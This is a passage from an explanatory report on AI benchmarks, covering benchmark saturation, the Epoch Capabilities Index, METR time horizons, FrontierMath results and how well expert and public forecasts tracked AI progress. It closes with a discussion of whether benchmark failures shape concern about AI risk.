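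By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated. Saturation was only weakly related to age, although according to the paper's summary it increases with age. About 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, against 55% of those more than five years old, and the trend in the index was not statistically significant. In a model that considered all the properties together, however, age and size were the two most consistent factors, with larger tests less saturated. Part of the difference by size follows from the formula, because more items mean a smaller standard error and so a lower index for the same scores.

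Tests curated by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Akhtar and colleagues cite ARC-AGI as one that had lasted, but the best models now score above 95% on both of its grid versions. Expert curation may delay saturation, though the difference could also reflect age, since the crowdsourced tests in the sample were older.

Keeping the test data secret made no measurable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out useful protection. Whether a test was multiple choice or open-ended also made little difference.

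The study does not show whether failure filtering shortens or lengthens a benchmark's life, because none of its six hypotheses was about filtering. Akhtar and colleagues cite Dynabench and suggest that adversarial collection may help a benchmark last, but they base this on individual examples.

### Benchmarks that drop out of the record

Any list of famous benchmarks leaves out most tests. Akhtar and colleagues found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports from AI developers and considered only those that appeared in at least five reports. They added others from widely cited papers and targeted searches, but every benchmark needed an up-to-date ranking of several models, which excluded tests that developers ignored, whether hard or easy.

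Survivorship bias could hide a stronger link between a benchmark's age and its saturation. If developers stop reporting an old test once models master it, the old tests still in use will be unusually durable. The bias could also make the link look stronger than it is, because developers may have abandoned some old tests on which models never made progress.

Models solve other tests before the public hears of them. On a podcast from Epoch AI, the engineer Tom Adamczewski described developing MirrorCode, a benchmark in which a model has to recreate a program without seeing its source code. He had expected it to be very hard, but models mastered many of the early tasks before the benchmark came out. One task was to recreate a program of about 16,000 lines that converts formatted text into web pages, which he guessed would take an engineer without AI several weeks.

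MirrorCode's early tasks are known because the project continued and its developer talked about them. Greg Burnham, on the same podcast, recommended that builders first publish a few difficult sample tasks and move to another project if models solve them. That saves money, but it also means that whole benchmarks get built only if models fail the samples. Burnham acknowledged this drawback, arguing that a benchmark models pass on its release day is still useful because it shows what they can do.

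Published tests can make AI look less capable than it is, because builders abandon some projects when models succeed at them. A list of beaten benchmarks can also make progress look more uniform than it is, because it leaves out tests that stayed hard and fell out of use. Nobody has counted the abandoned projects or the disused tests, so it is unclear which omission matters more.

GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, shows that not every benchmark saturates almost at once. Its builders finished it at the end of 2023, before today's step-by-step reasoning models existed, and Burnham dates its saturation to the winter of 2025, about two years later. GPQA scores jumped when OpenAI released o1, but the benchmark remained useful, while o1 saturated some mathematics tests that were supposed to be hard.

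Burnham credits the effort that went into GPQA. Several experts reviewed each question, and experts in other fields tried it, so the builders knew, for example, that physicists found the chemistry questions difficult. They chose questions partly by how hard people found them. GPQA lasted two years, longer than most recent benchmarks, but scores on Humanity's Last Exam, which used a strict failure filter, are still below 90% after nearly two years.

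### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Even a well-made test separates models only within a certain range of ability. *A benchmark is a sensor* points out that spreading out the difficulty of the questions widens that range but leaves fewer questions at each level, which makes the results noisier. Combining many tests can widen the range without adding this noise.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, according to Epoch AI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), written with researchers from Google DeepMind, introduced the method. It gives each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and relates them by the logistic formula from educational testing, with the slope added:

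expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

The slope determines how quickly scores rise around 50%, the expected score when ability equals difficulty. Epoch AI illustrates this with ARC-AGI and WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks. Both have an estimated difficulty of 145.4.

| Model's ability on the index | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
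|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

An improvement of about 13 points takes a model from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, while the same rise on WeirdML takes about 35 points. Steady progress therefore looks much more sudden on ARC-AGI.

Epoch AI estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes at once, choosing the values that best fit the whole collection of published scores. Overlapping results make this possible. Suppose two tests each have a slope of 0.1, and model A scores 73% on the old test and 27% on the new one. Its ability must be 10 points above the old test's difficulty and 10 points below the new test's, so the new test is 20 points harder. Model B takes only the new test and scores 50%, which puts its ability 10 points above model A's. Its expected score on the old test is therefore 88%.

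The real calculation also allows for noise and gives a range of plausible values for each model. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% contain little information about ability. The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and there is no maximum.

This method largely solves the problem that made Artificial Analysis' top score fall from 73 to 50 when it replaced its tests. When a hard benchmark is added and every model does badly on it, the calculation attributes the low scores to the benchmark's difficulty, so the models' ability estimates stay roughly the same.

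Failure filtering can still bias the result. Suppose the two models in the invented example are equally able, but A scored 27% and B scored 50% on the new test because the builder chose questions that A had failed. The calculation doesn't account for the filtering, so it wrongly rates B 10 points higher, half the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The error is probably much smaller in practice, because the index includes many models that weren't used for filtering, and each has scores on several tests.

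Steep benchmarks also affect the ability estimates more. If two tests are equally noisy, the formula implies that a score near the middle of ARC-AGI's range is about seven times as informative about ability as one near the middle of WeirdML's, because information grows with the square of the slope. A filtered test whose questions are all similarly hard is likely to have a steep slope, so it could strongly influence the estimates while models are passing through its range.

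Using a single number also assumes that tests have the same order of difficulty for everyone. This assumption holds fairly well for AI models, whose scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) offers two possible reasons. Models may have a general ability, somewhat like IQ in people, or developers may work on every major field before each release. In the second case, a model's index score would reveal much less about tasks that developers had not worked on.

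The assumption fails when the scale includes people, because some tests are trivial for them and hard for AI. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index with human* tries to fix this by giving each test-taker four abilities instead of one. Epoch AI warns that specialized models can also score low on its index despite being very capable in their own field.

### METR's time horizons

METR replaced percentage scores with the length of task that a model can complete. It set out the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which used 170 tasks, mostly in software and AI research. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the steps:

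1. Skilled professionals attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it relies on estimates instead.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
4. The time at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, though agents usually finish them much faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and the rate on individual tasks can be very different. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

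The time horizon depends heavily on the 50% threshold. Epoch AI pointed out that in early 2025 the best model had a horizon of about an hour at 50% reliability but about 15 minutes at 80%. Extending the curve to 99% would give less than a minute. METR considers a 99% figure too sensitive to broken tasks and modeling choices to report, since measuring it would require many more very short tasks.

Unlike an ordinary score, a model's time horizon need not fall when testers add harder tasks, because they place each task on the scale by how long people take to complete it, not by whether models fail it. But if testers kept only the ten-hour tasks that models failed, which METR's published method does not call for, the fitted curve would fall too early and the horizon would be too short.

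METR's time-horizon scale has no upper limit, but its tasks can saturate like those of any other benchmark. Estimating a horizon requires some tasks that the model solves and some that it fails, and METR ran short of tasks that models fail. The newsletter Understanding AI reported a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

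METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR originally estimated a doubling time of seven months.

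The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But counting people's failed attempts lengthened the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. Such an error would shift the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope.

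The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analyzed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty barely increases between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. When the horizon doubles several times in quick succession, part of the reason may be that longer tasks in that range are hardly any harder.

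### How the choice of tasks affects both scales

Chess is the clearest example of how much a time horizon depends on the tasks used to measure it. Epoch AI reports that the economist Tamay Besiroglu applied a similar analysis to chess programs and got a horizon of hours or days for the early 1990s and decades for modern programs. The exact figures mean little, because the calculation relies on a speculative conversion of chess ratings into human thinking time. But these programs could do almost nothing except play chess, so their long horizons did not make them generally capable.

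The same problem appeared with language models in 2025. When the best model had a one-hour horizon on METR's tasks, AI systems succeeded at only a little over 40% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of simple computer use. People succeeded at about 73% of them, typically in under two minutes. Yet models could also find information in texts that would take most people days to read. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. METR's tasks are well specified and a program can mark them, which tends to make AI look more capable.

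METR's November update included some tasks that require more judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models that can complete a week-long programming task can evidently still fail at work that an evaluator might do in much less time.

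The Epoch Capabilities Index draws on more fields, but Epoch AI acknowledges that the index inherits most of the limitations of its benchmarks. Developers can train for particular tests, and few tests include the complications of real work. If all 41 benchmarks leave out a skill, no statistical method can measure that skill from their scores.

Analysts sometimes use one scale to check the other. *METR Time Horizons* considers whether the faster doubling could be an artifact of METR's coding tasks, and notes that progress on the Epoch index also became about twice as fast in early 2024. This agreement makes an error specific to METR's tasks less likely. The agreement is weaker evidence about AI's abilities in general, because both scales rely heavily on tasks with easily checked answers, and developers have concentrated on such tasks.

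People now cite the Epoch index as evidence about the pace of AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models have gained points on the index about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) objects that no existing scale measures AI ability in equal units, so "twice as fast" has no fixed meaning. A sustained change on a broad scale is still worth explaining, particularly if it also appears on scales with different units and tasks.

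In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own operations. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the two highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but neither met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

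## FrontierMath and expert forecasts of AI progress

People who take a benchmark's launch score as a measure of how far AI has to go are likely to expect slow progress. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, can show whether forecasters make this mistake, because several groups predicted its scores and models have since nearly mastered it.

### From 2% to over 90%

Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024, with funding from OpenAI. A mathematician who later wrote problems for it recalls in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) that the benchmark was a response to AI's silver-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad earlier that year. Models had begun to solve the hardest school problems, so the organizers looked for something more advanced. The best model solved about 2% of the new problems.

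According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours, and the hardest take days. Epoch AI keeps all but twelve of the problems private. A model can reason at length and run code, and must then submit a short program that returns the exact answer, often a whole number or formula. A computer can mark such answers, and lucky guesses are rare.

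The original 300 problems, called Tiers 1 to 3, range from undergraduate mathematics to work suited to an advanced graduate student. In 2025, after scores on these problems had risen, Epoch AI added Tier 4, a set of 50 short research projects written by professors and postdocs. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) quotes Epoch AI's prediction that some Tier 4 problems might remain "unsolved by AI for decades".

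FrontierMath differs from Humanity's Last Exam because Epoch AI describes its difficulty by how long researchers would need to solve the problems, and mentions no rule for discarding problems that a model had solved. But the organizers still chose each level of difficulty because models were doing well on the level below.

| Date | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 2% | |
| December 2024 | About 25% (o3, tested by OpenAI) | |
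| Autumn 2025 | 24.8% (GPT-5) | 13% (GPT-5 Pro) |
| End of 2025 | 40.7% | |
| March 2026 | 50% (GPT-5.4 Pro) | 38% (GPT-5.4 Pro) |
| May 2026 | | 48% (AI co-mathematician) |
| September 2026, corrected edition | 94% | 98% (GPT-6 Astra) |

The scores come from tests run in different ways. o3's best result in Epoch AI's own tests was 18.7%, compared with 25% in OpenAI's. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used better software, more computing power or a different selection of problems. In November 2025 Epoch AI allowed models ten times as much text per problem, because they were increasingly running out of room. The 48% score in May came from a system of AI agents with no limit on how much it could write.

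In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had found fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems. In June, Epoch AI released a corrected edition that repaired 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the total. Scores rose for all models and their ranking stayed broadly the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Part of the jump from 50% to 94% on Tiers 1 to 3 therefore came from correcting the benchmark.

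These errors also change what earlier scores mean. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* treated the problems that no model could solve as a limit on the models. If a third of the problems had no correct answer on file, a perfect mathematician would have scored about 67%, so faulty problems may account for much of that limit. On the same assumption, the score of 40.7% at the end of 2025 corresponds to about 61% of the sound problems.

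OpenAI's access to the benchmark is another possible source of error. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI had all 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and the solutions to 237 of them. It also had 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, with their solutions. On Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 52% on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% on the rest. On Tier 4, it scored 25% on the problems OpenAI had and 55% on the others. Neither difference was statistically significant, so there is no clear sign that access raised the scores.

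A model can reach the right answer without doing the expected work. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem, apparently with the help of a 2011 preprint that the problem's author hadn't known about. Finding the preprint was useful research, but it made the problem easier than the author had intended.

By September 2026, OpenAI had reported a score of 98% on Tier 4 for *GPT-6 Astra*, so the model missed about one problem. This came a little over a year after the tier was introduced, although Epoch AI had suggested that some of its problems could remain unsolved for decades.

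### Problems that nobody had solved

As models mastered problems with known answers, Epoch AI turned to unsolved ones. It released a pilot version of FrontierMath: Open Problems in January 2026 and launched the benchmark in July. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that mathematicians proposed the problems and an editorial board chose those that would interest other mathematicians and had remained unsolved after serious attempts. Each problem comes with a program that can check a proposed solution, for instance by testing whether a graph has the required properties.

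Epoch AI doesn't report percentage scores for this set. It removes a problem once someone solves it, because a later solution would not be a discovery. It also estimates that between 10% and 40% of the problems can't be solved in the required form, so nobody knows what the maximum score would be. The set favors questions whose answer is a concrete object, and Epoch AI acknowledges that AI may be unusually good at those.

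GPT-5.4 Pro solved none of the open problems when Epoch AI first tested it. *Epoch confirms GPT5.4 Pro solved a frontier math open problem* reports that it soon became the first model to solve one, a problem about hypergraphs. Three other models then solved the same problem using general-purpose software. The initial score of zero was again a poor guide to what existing models could do.

A separate benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, appeared on 1 September 2026. Its 68 conjectures come from a website that collects questions posed or popularized by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, picked the problems he considered most interesting and difficult from 652 open ones (Adamczewski and Bloom, *FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). A model has up to $300 per conjecture to prove or disprove it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. GPT-6 Astra solved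 two (3%), and four other models solved none.

This low score also depends on which problems were left. Bloom could only choose problems that were still open in August 2026, so the list excludes every Erdős problem that AI had already solved. Three of those were famous in their fields, and Bloom calls their solution a watershed. The 3% measures GPT-6 Astra's performance only on hard problems that earlier efforts by people and AI had not solved, not on Erdős's hard problems as a whole. Adamczewski and Bloom add that a model may find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean within the budget.

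AI continued to solve open problems outside the benchmark. In early December, djbinder (2026) wrote in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that AI systems, or people with heavy AI assistance, had solved dozens in the previous few months. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which djbinder calls arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

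### Forecasts that were too low

Hardly anyone had forecast such fast progress in mathematics. One of the earliest systematic records comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which the Forecasting Research Institute gathered predictions from 169 people. Some were experts on the subjects in question, and others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. The table shows how likely the two groups had thought the actual results on four AI questions, as given in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

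| Outcome | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (college-level questions) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold medal at the mathematics olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Progress exceeded expectations on all four questions, and superforecasters gave the results an average probability of only 9.7%. One result with a probability of 9% would not show that the forecasts were mistaken, since unlikely things happen. Four such results are stronger evidence, but they are not independent, because the same advances in language models improved all of them.

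The forecasters weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity to fall much further than it did, and they expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they did.

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has surveyed AI scientists, economists, policy specialists and company staff since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results from the panel's 339 experts. The median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath's Tiers 1 to 3 by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. AI reached 94% in September 2026, about four years before the forecast date.

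Murphy and colleagues state that 23% of experts in the same survey "expect saturation of the benchmark" by 2030. Each expert gave a range of forecasts, including a median, the score they thought AI was as likely to exceed as to miss. For 23% of the experts, that median was 90% or higher. The 23% figure is easy to misread as the chance that experts gave saturation. It excludes anyone whose median was 85%, even if they thought a score above 90% was quite likely.

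LEAP's later surveys asked about other tests, including the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on it would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader's comment on the article pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The previous leaders had solved one each and three different problems between them. The forecast was still too low, but the miss looks more dramatic than it was because a few problems account for most of the gap.

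In April and May 2026 LEAP repeated one of its original questions for the first time. The question was about AI's effect on society. On a ten-point scale of technological importance, the experts' average forecast for 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Because the question wasn't about FrontierMath, the results don't show how far experts changed their minds about the benchmark.

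Experts in the same survey forecast the length of software tasks that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours, compared with a baseline of 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* notes that METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed.

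In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who took part in LEAP, compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. In August 2025, Todd had predicted that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. His forecasts were more optimistic than most of the panel's, but AI passed the 2026 figure within months and almost reached the 2030 figure in September 2026.

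Todd also cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate for when AI would solve a major open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute selected these seven problems in 2000 and offered a prize for each. AI appears to have solved one of them, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Todd had estimated a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027.

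This was one person's review of a selected set of forecasts, including his own, not a random sample. Three of Todd's five formal forecasts fell within the ranges he had given, and the other two were too low. He and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on economic growth and employment so far.

### A survey that came close

Other forecasters did much better over a shorter period. In late 2024 and early 2025, the website AI Digest collected predictions from 421 people about several AI results for the end of 2025. Most found the survey through its newsletter or its posts on X, and half expected AI to be able to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

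| Subject of the forecast | Best result known at the time | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2%, then 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, where 1 is the experts' level) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 55%, then 71.7% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
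| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on FrontierMath, which is the hardest for people of the mathematics and computing tests. It was 20 points too low on Cybench, which uses tasks from human competitions, and too high on SWE-bench Verified. If low scores on deliberately difficult tests were the main cause of bad forecasts, the error on FrontierMath should have been one of the largest.

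The forecasters were also fairly realistic about their uncertainty. Some gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of including the result. The result fell within about 77% of these ranges for FrontierMath and 70% for Cybench, but only 58% for revenue.

A few forecasts of FrontierMath scores were far too high. In February 2025, the median forecast of 15 people on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) was about 66%. The staff member who wrote Epoch AI's review also expected a score clearly above 50% and thought even 75% was reasonable. He reasoned that models would soon solve most of the graduate-level problems, but the problems' official difficulty levels poorly predicted which ones models could solve.

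The errors that Epoch AI found in 2026 make these comparisons less certain. Forecasters had to predict the published score, and the survey's median did that very well. But if 40.7% was equivalent to about 61% on sound problems, the survey's more cautious forecast underestimated the models' mathematical ability and may have looked accurate partly because of the faulty problems. The Metaculus forecast would then have been close to correct.

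Something similar probably happened with SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI was puzzled that scores had stopped at 80.9%, since forecasters had good reasons to expect more. OpenAI's later audit implied a limit of about 84%, below the median forecast of 88%, so the forecasters may have judged the models well but overestimated the quality of the test.

The median revenue forecast was about half the actual figure of $30.4 billion. Some of the error came from the questionnaire's starting figure of $4.7 billion, because OpenAI's part of it dated from August 2024. The correct total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. If forecasters had expected the same growth from that figure, their median would have been about $22 billion, still well below the actual revenue. People who follow AI closely therefore underestimated how much customers would pay for it, even though they were too optimistic about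 some benchmarks.

### Anchoring, trends and surprises

Anchoring is the psychological tendency to stay too close to a number one has just seen, and a launch score of 2% could have this effect. *Calabi-Yau at 50* describes a feeling at FrontierMath's launch that the benchmark would be safe for years and that models would not exceed 5%. This is one contributor's memory, written down after scores had risen, but it fits the idea that a very low score makes mastery seem remote.

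The release of o3's results in December 2024 offers a rough test because it came while AI Digest's survey was running. Before the release, the best score forecasters knew of was 2%, and their median forecast for the end of 2025 was about 30% too low. Afterwards, they knew of a score of about 25%, and their median forecast was about 10% too high. Epoch AI doesn't make clear whether these errors are relative or in percentage points. The earlier median was about 28% if they are relative and 11% if they are in percentage points.

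Traders on a small Manifold prediction market, *By when will AI score >= 80% on FrontierMath*, reacted in the same way. In mid-December 2024, they thought AI was most likely to reach 80% in 2028. By July 2025, they thought 2026 was most likely, which turned out to be right.

These changes are consistent with anchoring but don't prove it. The o3 result showed that models that reason step by step could solve difficult mathematics, and a careful forecaster should have raised their estimate in response to this new information. Even before o3, the survey's median was at least five times the launch score, so most respondents did not expect the score to stay near 2%.

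Some people reacted too strongly to the higher score. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that FrontierMath's main developer, Elliot Glazer, expected o3 to win an olympiad gold medal easily because it had scored 25% on the benchmark. The smaller o3-mini then scored 32% on FrontierMath with a programming tool but fell far short of gold-medal standard on olympiad problems. Forecasters can overestimate or underestimate AI capability when they assume that a benchmark score applies to other kinds of work.

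The best FrontierMath score was already near 25% when LEAP's experts made their forecasts, so anchoring on the launch score also can't explain why they were wrong. Traders on Manifold made an even clearer mistake in May 2026, when the Tier 4 record was already 48%. In the market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, they put the chance of a score of 90% or more by the end of the year at 4%. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% four months later, though the corrected answer key made that easier.

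Forecasters may instead have paid too little attention to trends. A few dozen people in AI Digest's survey explained their forecasts. On Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 points too low, Epoch AI found that some had only pointed out that the benchmark seemed hard, without extending the existing trend. Of the stated reasons, this comes closest to the mistake that benchmark selection would encourage. But many of the same group also said that AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on hacking tests because such scores would attract scrutiny.

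Todd blames two errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also failed to appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. He says his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025.

The trend on FrontierMath was hard to identify because a forecaster in August 2025 could have compared GPT-5's 24.8% with any of three earlier scores. For each comparison, the table extends the trend to the end of 2026, assuming that the odds of a correct answer kept growing at the same rate.

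| Earlier score | Implied score at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| 2% at launch, November 2024 | 98% |
| 18.7% for o3, released in April 2025, in Epoch AI's test | 58% |
| 25% for o3 in OpenAI's test, December 2024 | 25% |

The launch score might have caused anchoring, but it produces the most accurate forecast here. OpenAI's test of o3 and Epoch AI's test of GPT-5 used different methods, so comparing their results misleadingly suggests no progress. That apparent pause may help explain why Todd, in August 2025, predicted a lower score for the end of 2026 than AI Digest's forecasters had predicted for the end of 2025. But his 32% was well below even the 58% implied by Epoch AI's own tests, which showed the slower of the two rising trends.

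The 2022 tournament gives limited support to forecasting by extending trends. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. But the rule did well partly because some questions were about rare events or quantities that change slowly, so its success doesn't show that it would have predicted the AI results.

Knowing that benchmarks usually saturate fast doesn't fully prevent forecasting errors either. Some forecasters who overestimated SWE-bench Verified scores argued that scores rise quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve and that developers work hard to improve them. The Humanity's Last Exam organizers also knew that earlier benchmarks had saturated fast, and they were slightly too optimistic.

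Technical advances that few people foresaw explain some of the errors. The tournament took place in 2022, before companies had built models that reason at length, and no score available then could have shown how well that method would work. The o3 model raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to about 25% within weeks. Todd admits that he gave too little weight to the chance that progress would speed up again and expected a wider gap between solving problems with known answers and finding new ideas.

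Forecasters also underestimated AI on measures that weren't built from tasks it failed. The tournament's largest miss was on the olympiad, a contest for school students. Forecasters also underestimated revenue and progress on METR's time scale, which places tasks by how long people need to do them. Low scores on deliberately difficult benchmarks may have affected these forecasts too by lowering people's general opinion of AI, but respondents' published reasons don't show this.

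None of these four forecasting records isolates the effect of benchmark selection, because a low launch score, a misread trend and a technical surprise can all produce the same error. A direct test would give forecasters one model's scores on a random sample of problems and on a set of only the problems it failed. Some forecasters, picked at random, would also learn how the second set was chosen. If their predictions were higher and more accurate than those of forecasters who saw only the scores, selection would explain at least part of the error.

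## Judgements of risk and the timing of policy

Errors in judging AI matter most when companies and governments act on them. One worry is that tests chosen to expose AI's weaknesses make people complacent, so that rules come too late. The argument has five steps:

1. Well-known tests show AI failing.
2. Readers conclude that AI is weak.
3. They become less concerned about its dangers.
4. Governments put off making rules.
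5. Models master the tests, and complacency suddenly turns into alarm.

The histories of Humanity's Last Exam and ARC-AGI support the first step and show how quickly models can master a test. The other steps concern how people react, and there is little evidence on that. No one appears to have published a survey or experiment that measured whether seeing a benchmark result changes people's concern about AI. Studies of related questions have had mixed results.

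### From failures to a low opinion of AI

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested whether people judge an AI system's mistakes as they would judge a person's. ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of 414 school mathematics problems and the average person solved 67%, but how hard people found a problem did not predict whether ChatGPT would solve it. About 900 people guessed whether ChatGPT would solve one problem, saw how it did on another, and guessed again. They lowered their estimates more after it failed a problem that people find easy than after it failed a hard one, although failing an easy problem did not predict worse performance from this model.

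The same habit affected how parents judged a real product. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents useless answers from a parenting chatbot. Half saw mistakes that a person might make, and half saw stranger ones. For example, if a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install it is a more human mistake than advice on baby food. Confidence in the chatbot fell 80% more among parents who saw the stranger mistakes, and 39% of them then asked for a link to it, compared with 49% of the other group.

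These results suggest that absurd failures, such as those Google DeepMind looked for when it built Humanity's First Exam, could lower people's opinion of AI more than they should. They also imply the opposite error, because success on a problem that people find hard raised estimates more than success on an easy one. A gold medal in mathematics could therefore lead people to expect too much of AI elsewhere.

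The effect may not carry over to what people do. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, had 577 people watch an AI tool draw ten diagrams, with one, three or five mistakes. The participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one mistake to 21 cents after five. It was 23 cents when the mistakes were on the simplest diagrams and 25 cents when they were on the most complex ones, a small difference that chance could explain.

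Neither experiment used benchmark scores, and in both, people judged a single tool for a single job. Someone can stop using a chatbot because of a silly answer and still expect AI to become dangerous.

### From a low opinion to less concern

Public concern about AI seems hard to shift. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) summarizes an experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang with 2,440 US adults. Some read that AI would cause job losses by 2026, others by 2030 or 2060, and a control group read no forecast. Reading any of the forecasts raised concern about job losses but did not change which policies people supported. Earlier dates generally did not raise concern, or support for retraining, a basic income or limits on automation, more than later dates did. A low AI score on a set of puzzles probably affects public opinion even less than these forecasts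 did.

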